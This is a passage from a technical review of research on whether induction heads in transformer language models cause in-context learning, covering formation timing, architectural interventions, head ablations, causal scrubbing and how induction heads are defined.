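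The Harry Potter example and its systematic counterpart are evidence against a purely general improvement, because much of the change is what induction heads would produce. To separate the explanations properly, an experimenter would have to block induction heads while leaving other combinations of layers free to form. Aoyama and Wilcox made a start on this by penalising induction-like attention in two-layer models, which lowered the token-loss difference. Later experiments used models that trained without a phase change.

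Even if induction heads cause the entire jump, the 75% figure is doubtful. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats is only 63% of the final value. The share is at least 75% only if the difference starts at 0.1 nats or less, and the reported starting value is just "less than 0.15". Olsson and colleagues call it naive to read the figure as the share of in-context learning that induction heads perform.

### What determines when induction heads form

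Later work has made the timing of induction heads predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models of three sizes while varying two settings: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. They added six Pythia models, for 35 in total, and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens $N$ at which the best prefix-matching score starts to climb:

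$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. Larger updates therefore mean that induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. In six configurations repeated with three random starting points each, the timing hardly varied, which partly addresses the concern about having only one run per model.

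All the models in Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study had the same context size, and early in training they processed about the same number of tokens per update. If model size doesn't matter, the formula predicts that they should all change at about the same time, so their agreement adds little evidence about what causes the change.

However, for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, trained with about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192, the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, while the observed window is 1 to 3 billion. Those sequences are four times longer than any in the fitted data. The learning rate, which the formula omits, was also still rising at that point.

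Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and controlled two quantities. Frequency, $P(A, B, \ldots, A)$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that was followed by B. Reliability, $P(B \mid A, B, \ldots, A)$, is the probability that B also follows the repeated A. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. They did not form when the two values were swapped, although the rate of repeated pairs, which is the product of the two, was the same. A model thus learns to copy when copying usually predicts the next token correctly, and not merely when it has many chances to copy. The models also formed no induction heads on natural text when the context was 16 tokens or shorter.

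These results explain why induction heads form, but they only indirectly support the case that induction heads cause in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues measured attention and copying, not the token-loss difference. A sharper test would use their formula to shift when induction heads form and check whether the token-loss difference shifts too. Even a perfect match would not rule out a common cause, since batch size affects everything a model learns. The text itself could also be a common cause, because reliable repetition favors induction heads but may also favor other ways of reusing earlier text.

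### After the phase change

As Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, timing is stronger evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning during the phase change than at the end of training. In-context learning jumps suddenly during the phase change, and induction heads are a visible candidate for the cause. A large model then still has at least 98% of its training to go. The token-loss difference stays flat for the rest of training, but the mechanism behind it could change without affecting it.

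The set of induction heads changes during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters, each at up to ten points in training. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Of the heads in either the first set to meet this standard or the final set, only about a third were in both. In one model, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

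This turnover is less dramatic than it sounds. The final sets contain only three or four heads, so one head can change the figure greatly, and in one model the overlap was low only because new heads joined. Some heads that dropped out still helped by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. Other induction heads replaced those that left, so the mechanism may have stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed. Tigges and colleagues similarly concluded that in the name-completion task, individual heads changed but the overall procedure did not.

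Copying ability, too, can change greatly while the token-loss difference stays flat. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer models on 40 billion tokens. The token-loss difference levelled off at about 0.5 nats after roughly 1.85 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave the models 50 strings of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of the strings, and asked for the next six. Accuracy remained low until 10 billion tokens and rose sharply at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare the delay to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to succeed on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

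Part of the suddenness may come from the test, which requires all six tokens to be right. If a model gets each token right 60% of the time, independently, it produces the full string only 5% of the time, compared with 53% if it gets each token right 90% of the time. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look sudden. For the same reason, induction heads could already matter at 1.85 billion tokens, even though copying is still poor. A head that often points to the right token could help a lot on ordinary text, even if the model rarely gets all six tokens right.

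Lv and colleagues also found that the surge came after about 38,000 updates whether they halved or doubled the batch size. Going from half to double is a fourfold increase, which should cut the number of updates by about 40% according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because the formula predicts when prefix matching first rises, and the surge is in reliable copying, which comes much later. In the one model where Lv and colleagues checked, induction heads formed in shallow layers before deeper ones, so they may not all form in a single event.

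The flat curve in this study reveals little about the causal claim, because Lv and colleagues removed no heads and their models were too small to test on few-shot tasks. On such tasks, the phase change seems to mark the start of improvement. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in Pythia models starts to rise when induction heads appear, at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and continues to rise throughout training, while the strength of induction heads levels off or declines slightly. Function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples show, appear later, at around step 16,000.

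Observations during training and experiments on finished models provide evidence about different questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage, not that the formation of such heads caused in-context learning to develop. To test whether it did, researchers have to change when or whether induction heads can form.

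## Changing the architecture to make induction easier

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning by changing when the heads could form. They gave every head easy access to the previous token, so that even a one-layer model could do induction, and tracked the token-loss difference through training.

### Smeared keys

A standard one-layer model can't do induction because the key at each position depends only on the token there. Olsson and colleagues mixed in the key of the token before it:

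$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training. The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$ into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key, and queries and values are unchanged. The head is an ordinary one when the weight is 1, but as the weight approaches 0, each later token's key comes to describe the token before it.

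In the sequence "plum seven over grey plum", preceded by a start token, an induction head at the second "plum" should attend to "seven". Suppose the query there scores 10 against the ordinary key of "plum" and 0 against every other key.

| Weight on a token's own key | Score at first "plum" | Score at "seven" | Score at second "plum" | Attention to "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary head) | 10 | 0 | 10 | under 0.01% |
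| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 99% |

The value at "seven" still comes from "seven" alone, so the head copies the right token. Because the smeared key replaces the previous-token head, the circuit fits in one layer.

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the phase change should now happen in one-layer models, and perhaps earlier than usual in deeper ones. But if induction heads are only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

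They trained smeared-key models the same way as their other small models. The token-loss difference now jumped in one-layer models, where it had never risen much before, and jumped earlier in two-layer models. Both results fit the first hypothesis.

### How far the inference reaches

This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed one part of the model and the jump moved. It also weakens the common-cause explanation, because the jump now occurs even in models with no second attention layer to combine with the first. So in small models, access to the previous token is enough for the jump to occur.

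But that access could help with more than induction. A head with smeared keys could attend to any word that followed "Mr", or any number that followed a currency sign, whether or not the current token had occurred before. Such heads could also lower the loss late in a text, so the shift in timing alone can't separate their contribution from that of induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, and accept that larger models may also use others. They write that in-context learning forms earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but they present smeared-key models with only one and two layers. A two-layer model has room for few rival mechanisms, so it is a poor test for the staggered improvement that the second hypothesis predicts. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models.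 The evidence also covers only the token-loss difference, and few-shot accuracy might respond differently.

### A similar change in larger models

In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried a method similar to smeared keys at much larger scale. It mixes each token's key with the previous token's key, and each value with the previous value, using four learned numbers per head. On random sequences with repeated tokens, a one-layer model with this change learned induction much faster than a standard two-layer model with twice as many parameters. The change didn't help small models memorise fixed three-token sequences, so its benefit in these tests was fairly specific to induction.

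They then trained models with 2.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| MMLU format | Standard model | Shifted keys and values | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the text of each answer, no examples | 30.4% | 32.2% | 1.8 |
| Choose a letter, no examples | 33.1% | 37.1% | 4.0 |
| Choose a letter, five examples | 37.3% | 40.9% | 3.6 |

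The altered model scores higher overall, but the five examples add 3.8 points to its score, compared with 4.1 for the standard model. It may still be better at using context, since its lead over the standard model is larger in the two formats that require choosing a letter, where the model must connect an answer with its label in the prompt.

Induction may not be the reason for these gains. A head that does induction in one layer must combine the previous token's key with the current token's value. Of the 128 sets of keys and values in the trained model, only 17 leaned towards that arrangement, while 102 took both mainly from the same token. The change may also make training easier in general. At a very high learning rate, training the standard 1.5-billion-parameter model failed with all five random seeds, while training the altered model succeeded with all five.

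### Learning an invented language from its strings

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with architectures that have no standard attention. It tested whether the models can learn an unfamiliar artificial language from the prompt. A random machine with 4 to 12 internal states generates each language. In each state, the machine emits one of up to four possible symbols at random, and that symbol determines its next state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the test machines are all new to the model. A prediction counts as correct if the machine could have emitted that symbol next.

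Transformers did best of the ten architectures by a wide margin. Unless they had a very large training set, most of the others did worse than a simple program that takes the last one or two symbols and counts which symbols followed them earlier in the prompt. No architecture did well with only one layer. The architectures differed much less on a simpler task, recalling which symbol had followed a given one. All but one succeeded at it after 5,000 training examples.

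Akyürek and colleagues examined an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, so that each vector could carry the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens. Given "A B C … A B", it attended to C. They call this an n-gram head, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and describe it as a higher-order induction head.

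This head didn't favour tokens emitted from the machine's current state, which it might have done if the model had learned how the machine operates. A large transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a program that counts three-token sequences (an average distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36), on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

Attention patterns show where a head attends but not whether its output matters. Akyürek and colleagues therefore added n-gram heads to two other architectures, RetNet and GLA, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. These heads attend equally to every position where the preceding tokens match the latest ones. This pattern is fixed, and the model learns only how to use what the heads retrieve. The table gives accuracy after training on 2,500 examples.

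| Model | No added heads | Match one token | Match one and two | Match one, two and three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | | | |

The heads that match one token are ordinary induction heads. They helped GLA greatly but RetNet only slightly, and both models needed heads that match two tokens to reach the transformer's accuracy. Induction is therefore enough to close the gap on this task if it includes two-token matching. However, the task favours such heads because counting short sequences is a good strategy for these languages.

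On real text the effect was smaller. In models with 340 million parameters, Akyürek and colleagues replaced two layers with n-gram heads and MLPs of the same total size. In the transformer, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell from 16.96 to 15.82, a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats. The transformer gained more than RetNet or GLA, even though it can form induction heads by itself. The models were trained on only 7 billion tokens, so the transformer's own induction heads may still have worked poorly. We also can't tell from the average loss whether the gain came late in the text, where in-context learning matters most.

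### How much of attention's advantage is recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, asked which tokens account for attention's advantage on ordinary text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and others used convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using learned weights that depend on each token's distance and not on its content.

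They singled out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Dursley" in a text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice. They left out pairs that had appeared more than 1,250 times in training, since a model could have memorised those. The remaining tokens are the ones a literal induction head predicts. They make up only 6.4% of the text, but on average they accounted for 82% of the gap in loss between attention and the convolutional models.

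On the repeated pairs, an attention model with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats, while Hyena, a convolutional model with 158 million, had a loss of 1.61. The pairs make up only 6.4% of tokens, but this difference of 0.84 nats adds about 0.05 nats to Hyena's average loss, which is the whole gap between the two models. Hyena was very slightly better on all other tokens. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted the repeated pairs worse than an attention model with 70 million.

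The researchers also tested the explanation by adding attention to fewer than 10% of a convolutional model's layers and letting it act only where a pair was repeated. This was enough for the model to beat the transformer on overall perplexity.

The 82% figure is a share of the difference in average loss between two kinds of model, not the share of in-context learning that induction heads perform. Convolutional models also use context, for instance to keep to a topic, and the comparison leaves out whatever both kinds do equally well. Because the figure is based on average loss, it also doesn't cover few-shot tasks.

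The result is good evidence that attention mainly adds literal recall at this scale. It offers less support for the looser induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Matching a word with its translation or a phrase with a similar one would mostly help on tokens outside the repeated pairs, where attention had almost no advantage over the better convolutional models. Either looser matching does little to reduce average loss in models of this size, or convolutional models can do it about as well.

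### Induction without attention heads

If a model without attention heads can learn in context, then in-context learning doesn't require induction heads in the strict sense. This doesn't show how transformers do it, because two architectures can learn in context in different ways. It also isn't evidence against induction as a procedure, since the model might carry out that procedure with other parts.

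The best-studied examples are state-space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Mamba is the best-known family. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on lists of 32 pairs, written like "A 2 C 3 F 9". Each list was followed by the first symbol of one pair, and the model had to give the second. The largest transformer gave the right answer an average probability of 100%, and the largest Mamba model gave it 90%.

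To find the mechanism, they replaced the first symbol of the pair being asked about ("C" in the example, if the question is "C") with another symbol, which made the prediction wrong. They then restored the original internal vector at one position at a time. In the transformer, restoring it at the partner, "3", made the prediction correct again. The model had therefore stored "C" at the position of "3", as the induction circuit requires.

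Mamba instead relied on its short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. In nearly all the Mamba models that learned the task, the convolution carried information about "C" one position further, to the start of the next pair, and the running summary handled the retrieval. Arora, Rathi and colleagues count this as induction because it has the same two stages, association and then retrieval. Mamba failed when they shortened the convolution to cover only the current token, but regained the ability when the convolution also covered the previous token. Adding the previous token is almost the same change as smearing the keys, and it had the same effect in a very different architecture.

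*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) provides a theoretical counterpart, analysing simplified versions of both architectures on a regression task. When each output depends on an input at an earlier position, attention needs an extra layer to bring the two together, while a state-space model can use its convolution. But when the model must look up an earlier input by its content, the state-space models studied need to be exponentially wider than a model with standard attention.

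Large pretrained models provide similar evidence. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a two-step retrieval mechanism in both transformers and state-space models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head condenses a stretch of text, such as an answer option, into the vector at its last token. A later head collects these summaries and picks out the one needed. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling either head cut MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

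Like induction, this mechanism uses one head to prepare information at a position and another to retrieve it, but it doesn't require a repeated token. Bick and colleagues found that state-space models carry it out less sharply and need more heads to do so. In hybrids, which combine many state-space layers with a few attention layers, the attention layers do the retrieval. Replacing a single retrieval head in a trained state-space model with an attention head also raised the model's scores.

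Few-shot results fit this division of labour, though not on every task. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), Mamba did worse than a transformer on the invented languages of Akyürek and colleagues, while hybrids learned faster and reached higher accuracy than either. On GINC, another artificial language test, only an LSTM had better few-shot accuracy than Mamba. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and a hybrid beat the matching transformer on all 12 standard language tasks. On MMLU with five examples, the hybrid scored higher than pure Mamba-2 throughout training but lower than the transformer at first.

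A few attention layers are therefore enough for strong few-shot performance. These scores don't show which heads are responsible. A hybrid's attention layers could contain induction heads, the retrieval heads that Bick and colleagues describe, or both.

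## Small models and the extrapolation to large ones

The hypothesis has its best support in small transformers without MLPs, where researchers can read the induction circuit from the weights, remove each head in turn and compare the effects. Olsson and colleagues argue that what holds in these models probably holds in large ones too.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

An induction head must match and copy, and in an attention-only model both abilities can be measured from the weights. To test for copying, researchers compute a matrix that gives, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. If the head copies, each token mainly raises its own logit, so the matrix resembles the identity matrix and its eigenvalues are mostly positive. To test for matching, they compute a second matrix that gives, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the head attends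 from one to the position right after the other. Positive eigenvalues here mean that the head attends to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current token. In the small models that the Anthropic group had studied earlier, every induction head passed both tests.

The pattern is even clearer in a model that learns only induction. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to look up an item's label in a list of pairs. Each layer's weights had one dominant diagonal, which handled attention to the previous position in the first layer, matching in the second and copying in the output layer.

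They also analysed a simplified version of the model and proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change only 19 numbers, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of these grew large, one for each step of the circuit. When they let only those three change, the induction head formed slightly sooner than before. An induction head can therefore form without any other mechanism, at least on a task that requires no other.

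Because Olsson and colleagues know how induction heads work, they can predict the heads' effect without running the model. An induction head searches the earlier text for an example that resembles the present case and copies what came next. A longer text contains more examples, so the head should help more at later tokens. This is a strong argument that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but it doesn't establish how much they contribute.

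"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues by elimination that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models. The only other plausible source in these models is crude copying heads, which attend to likely next words. One-layer models have copying heads too, yet their token-loss difference stays small, so the rest of the in-context learning in two-layer models must come from induction heads.

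This argument has a gap, because a copying head in the second layer can read what the first layer wrote and so may do more than its counterpart in a one-layer model. This is less of a concern for the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, where heads seemed to combine across layers mainly to form induction heads. Elimination also works only if the list of candidates is complete, and models with three to six layers could contain more candidates. Olsson and colleagues rate this argument as weak evidence for the majority claim, even in small attention-only models. They rate the overall evidence for those models as strong because of ablation experiments.

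### Removing heads one at a time

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations. They removed single heads from their small models at many points in training, using zero ablation with attention weights held fixed, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts each time.

In an attention-only model, this procedure makes every head a linear operation because it holds the attention weights fixed. Removing a head therefore subtracts exactly the terms it contributes to the logits, apart from a final rescaling, so the heads' separate effects nearly add up to all of the model's in-context learning.

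From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in these models came from induction heads. The result for the end of training matters because the timing evidence reveals little about how a finished model works.

Because the method preserves attention weights, the effect it attributes to the induction head also depends on the previous-token head, so the result concerns the whole circuit. Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, which gives those heads negative shares. "Almost all" is therefore not a fraction of a fixed total, as it would be if every head's share were positive.

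In a model with MLPs, removing a head no longer subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose two heads send signals $u$ and $v$ to an MLP, each 1 when its head is working and 0 when its head is removed. The table shows two ways the MLP might combine them.

| MLP output | Both heads | One head removed | Both removed | Apparent share of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, u+v)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| $\max(0, u+v-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

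If either of two heads is enough on its own, removing one has no effect, so both seem useless. If an MLP needs both heads, each seems to account for the whole effect, and their shares add up to 200%. Olsson and colleagues raise the first possibility. They conclude that ablation shows induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only suggests that they account for the majority of it in models with MLPs.

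The models with MLPs also produced some results that the group couldn't explain. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the four-layer model, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. Oddly, removing one late-forming head in the six-layer attention-only model had an effect similar to reversing the phase change, even though it was not an induction head.

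### How much of an induction head the textbook circuit explains

Ablation can show that a head matters even if no one understands what it does. In Adam Scherlis's replication at Redwood Research, described in the first section, idealised attention avoided only about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the induction head. Scherlis also found that the head's copying was slightly inexact, sometimes raising the probability of tokens with a similar meaning.

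In the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood describes a later, stricter test on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. To test a hypothesis that some input to a head doesn't matter, the researchers replace that input with the corresponding one from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should not change.

They measured loss on tokens that come after words for which induction is especially useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised this to 0.213, so the heads reduced loss by 0.053. The table shows how much of this reduction the model recovered when the induction heads received only the inputs they need under each hypothesis. The first three columns of figures show the results of restricting the queries, keys or values alone, and the last shows the results of restricting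 all three at once.

| Inputs that the hypothesis says matter | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit: tokens themselves for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact attention of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

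The textbook circuit accounts for only about a third of what the induction heads contribute. Much of the shortfall arises because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which alters its vector in a regular way, and the induction heads have learned to rely on the altered vector. The rest suggests that the induction heads match on several tokens and use the output of more than one earlier head.

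The 35% and 65% figures aren't directly comparable, because Scherlis replaced only the head's attention pattern, whereas the later test restricted what the head could read. Neither figure contradicts the ablation results, since the heads still perform a kind of matching and copying. But both weaken one step in the extrapolation to large models. If the simple circuit describes an induction head this incompletely in a two-layer model with no MLPs, finding that circuit in a 40-layer model is even weaker evidence of what the head does there.

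### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Artificial tasks let researchers control what a model has to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only models on prompts that showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images for the model to label. Labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model could succeed only by using the prompt. Accuracy first stayed at 50%, because the model had learned only to choose one of the two labels it saw. It then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

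All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet when the researchers kept only the strongest head in that layer, accuracy was still 98%. Removing heads one at a time would have made all of them seem nearly irrelevant. The previous-token heads were also redundant, and each could serve more than one induction head. Such redundancy would make single-head removals understate the role of induction heads, so it gives no reason to think that Olsson and colleagues overestimated it.

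Singh and colleagues also intervened during training with a method they call clamping, which holds parts of the circuit in their finished form from the start while the model learns the rest. The loss fell smoothly when only copying was left to learn, and roughly smoothly when only matching was. When the model had to learn two or more parts together, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped.

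A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts (carrying the previous token forward, matching, and copying), and suppose the task needs their product to equal 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

If $b$ and $c$ already equal 1 and $a$ is 0.1, then $a$ grows at a rate of 0.9. If all three are 0.1, $a$ grows at about 0.01, roughly 90 times slower. No part improves much until the others have, and then they all improve quickly.

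Three parts that depend on one another are therefore enough to make the phase change sudden, without the general discovery of how to combine layers that the common-cause explanation supposes. However, the same reasoning applies to any other circuit with several parts, so it doesn't rule out other circuits forming at the same time.

### From copying to estimating probabilities

In the tasks above, each prompt contains one correct answer to copy. Natural text is less certain, since "Mrs" may precede several names. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied the simplest case of this kind. A Markov chain with two or three symbols generates each training sequence, and the next symbol depends only on the current one, with probabilities that differ from sequence to sequence. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before and $j$ followed it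 $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate that $j$ comes next is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $k$ is the number of symbols and all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance.

In the sequence A B A A B A B A, the current symbol is A. B has followed A three times, and A has followed A once, so the formula gives B a probability of 4/6, or 67%. A model that only counted symbols would favor A, which makes up five of the eight symbols.

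Two-layer attention-only transformers came close to the best possible loss on this task, while a one-layer transformer failed. The second-layer head spread its attention over all the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, so its output reflected their frequencies. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. During training, the models first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the symbols' overall frequencies, and only later switched to counting pairs of adjacent symbols, with a sudden drop in loss. Models learned to count pairs much sooner when the researchers made overall frequencies uninformative in the training sequences, so relying on those frequencies seems to delay learning to count pairs. On sequences where the next symbol depends on the last two, models went through one more stage and again came close to the best possible loss.

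*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this study assumed unlimited training data and didn't examine how well the model performs when the distribution of chains changes.

Exact matching has a drawback when the next token depends on many earlier ones, because long sequences rarely recur. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can also use partial matches. The circuit compares the last $k$ tokens with every earlier run of $k$ tokens. If $M$ is the set of places where they agree, the token that followed the earlier run gets a weight of

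$$w = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M} \beta_r\Big),$$

where $\beta_r$ is how much the head values agreement $r$ tokens back.

Suppose the text now ends in "plum seven" and only four earlier positions matter: "over" followed "plum seven" once, and "grey" followed "seven" three times when the word before "seven" was not "plum". If both $\beta$ values are 3, the full match has a weight of $e^6$ and each partial match $e^3$, so "over" gets 87% of the probability. If both are 1, it gets only 48%, because the three partial matches together outweigh the full one. Strong attention weights thus produce exact counting, while weaker ones blend in evidence from shorter matches, as older statistical language models did to cope with rare sequences.

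A token at the start of the text can serve the same purpose as the added 1 in Edelman and colleagues' formula. The head always gives this token some attention, which adds a small fixed amount to every token's count and keeps the model from assigning zero probability to anything it hasn't yet seen. D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained transformers learned the predicted attention patterns and matched or beat the classical counting methods.

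In these results, induction heads are more capable than the copying rule suggests, which fits Redwood's evidence that real heads match on several tokens. But only the number of matching tokens is flexible. The tokens must still be identical, and the head still predicts only what has already appeared, so it couldn't translate a word, as the looser induction proposed by Olsson and colleagues would require.

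Artificial tasks also don't measure how much induction heads contribute on real text, because researchers choose tasks that induction solves. Induction heads can also form differently in the two settings. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the training time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the prompt length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time. On natural text, Aoyama and colleagues' formula implies that doubling the context cuts the number of training updates needed by about 35%. A likely reason is that a longer text offers more repeats to learn from, while a longer list of pairs only adds distractions.

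### From six layers to forty

Olsson and colleagues base their last argument on the similarity between small and large models. All their models with more than one layer go through the phase change and end with about the same token-loss difference. They ask where the switch would occur if large models used a different mechanism, and why none of the measurements show it.

Other researchers have confirmed part of this continuity. Tom Lieberum reported in a comment on the 2022 paper that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, including one GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, also contain heads that meet the definition of an induction head. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learn tasks fastest after similar numbers of training tokens, and that several kinds of head also appear at similar points. This similar timing supports the idea that small models are a useful guide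 to large ones. But it applies equally to heads that do not perform induction, so it doesn't show that induction heads account for the same share of in-context learning in large models as in small ones.

The measurements might also miss a change in mechanism as models grow. The token-loss difference leaves out the early tokens, where large models gain most of their advantage. The benefit of few-shot examples, however, often grows with model size. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the relative importance of different kinds of attention head changes with scale.

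The models of Olsson and colleagues also differ in ways that bear directly on the argument:

| | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1–6 | 1–6 | 4–40 |
| Heads in the largest model | 72 | 72 | 1,600 |
| Where most induction heads form | Last layer | Second-to-last layer, in the 5- and 6-layer models | First half, in the 24- and 40-layer models |
| Heads removed to test their effect | Yes | Yes | No |

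An induction head in the last layer of an attention-only model can affect the prediction only by writing to the logits. In the 40-layer model, most induction heads have at least 20 layers after them, and those layers can process the heads' output further. These heads might matter even more than those in small models, or they might be only one of many components that contribute to in-context learning. Either way, a result about heads that write directly to the logits may not apply to them.

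Large models also have far more of the other combinations of heads that might explain the phase change. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs in which one head could read another's output. The 40-layer model, with 40 heads per layer, has about 1.25 million. Most of these pairs probably do nothing together, but induction needs only a few of them, and researchers can't eliminate the other candidates because they can't list them all.

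The largest models from which the group removed heads have six layers. A full-scale model with the same dimensions has 42 million parameters, and the largest model they observed has 13 billion, about 300 times as many. That model also has 22 times as many heads, and testing each one takes about 300 times as much computation, so repeating the full set of ablations would have taken several thousand times as much. Later researchers tested only the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in large pretrained models, which takes far less computation.

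## How broadly "induction head" is defined

Before researchers can remove the induction heads from a large model, they must decide which heads count. Definitions range from only heads with one particular arrangement of weights to almost any head that retrieves something similar from earlier text. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning therefore means different things under different definitions.

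### Strict definitions

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads from their weights, using the eigenvalues described in the previous section. Olsson and colleagues later admitted that this earlier work had been vague about the exact definition. It had found several behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had called any head in that cluster an induction head. The weight-based test for matching detects only heads that read a previous-token head's output through their keys, so it would miss the GPT-2 heads that work with copied positions.

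The behavioral definition, which requires prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, avoids this limitation. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the behavioral scores agree well with the weights, so the choice between the two definitions makes little difference there. They did not report this check for their full-scale models.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, dropped the copying requirement and selected heads by prefix matching alone. They argue that a high prefix-matching score is specific to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads often copy too. That is a good reason not to select heads by copying alone, but it doesn't show that copying can be ignored, because some heads attend to the right token and then make it less likely. They acknowledge that their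 score identifies only "behavioural" induction heads, and that confirming a true induction head requires verifying its mechanism.

The cut-off varies too. Crosbie and Shutova took the top 1% or 3% of heads, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. The highest-scoring head has a prefix-matching score of 0.98, but only about 3% of all heads reach 0.3, so the weakest heads in the larger set score about 0.3 and give most of their attention to other tokens.

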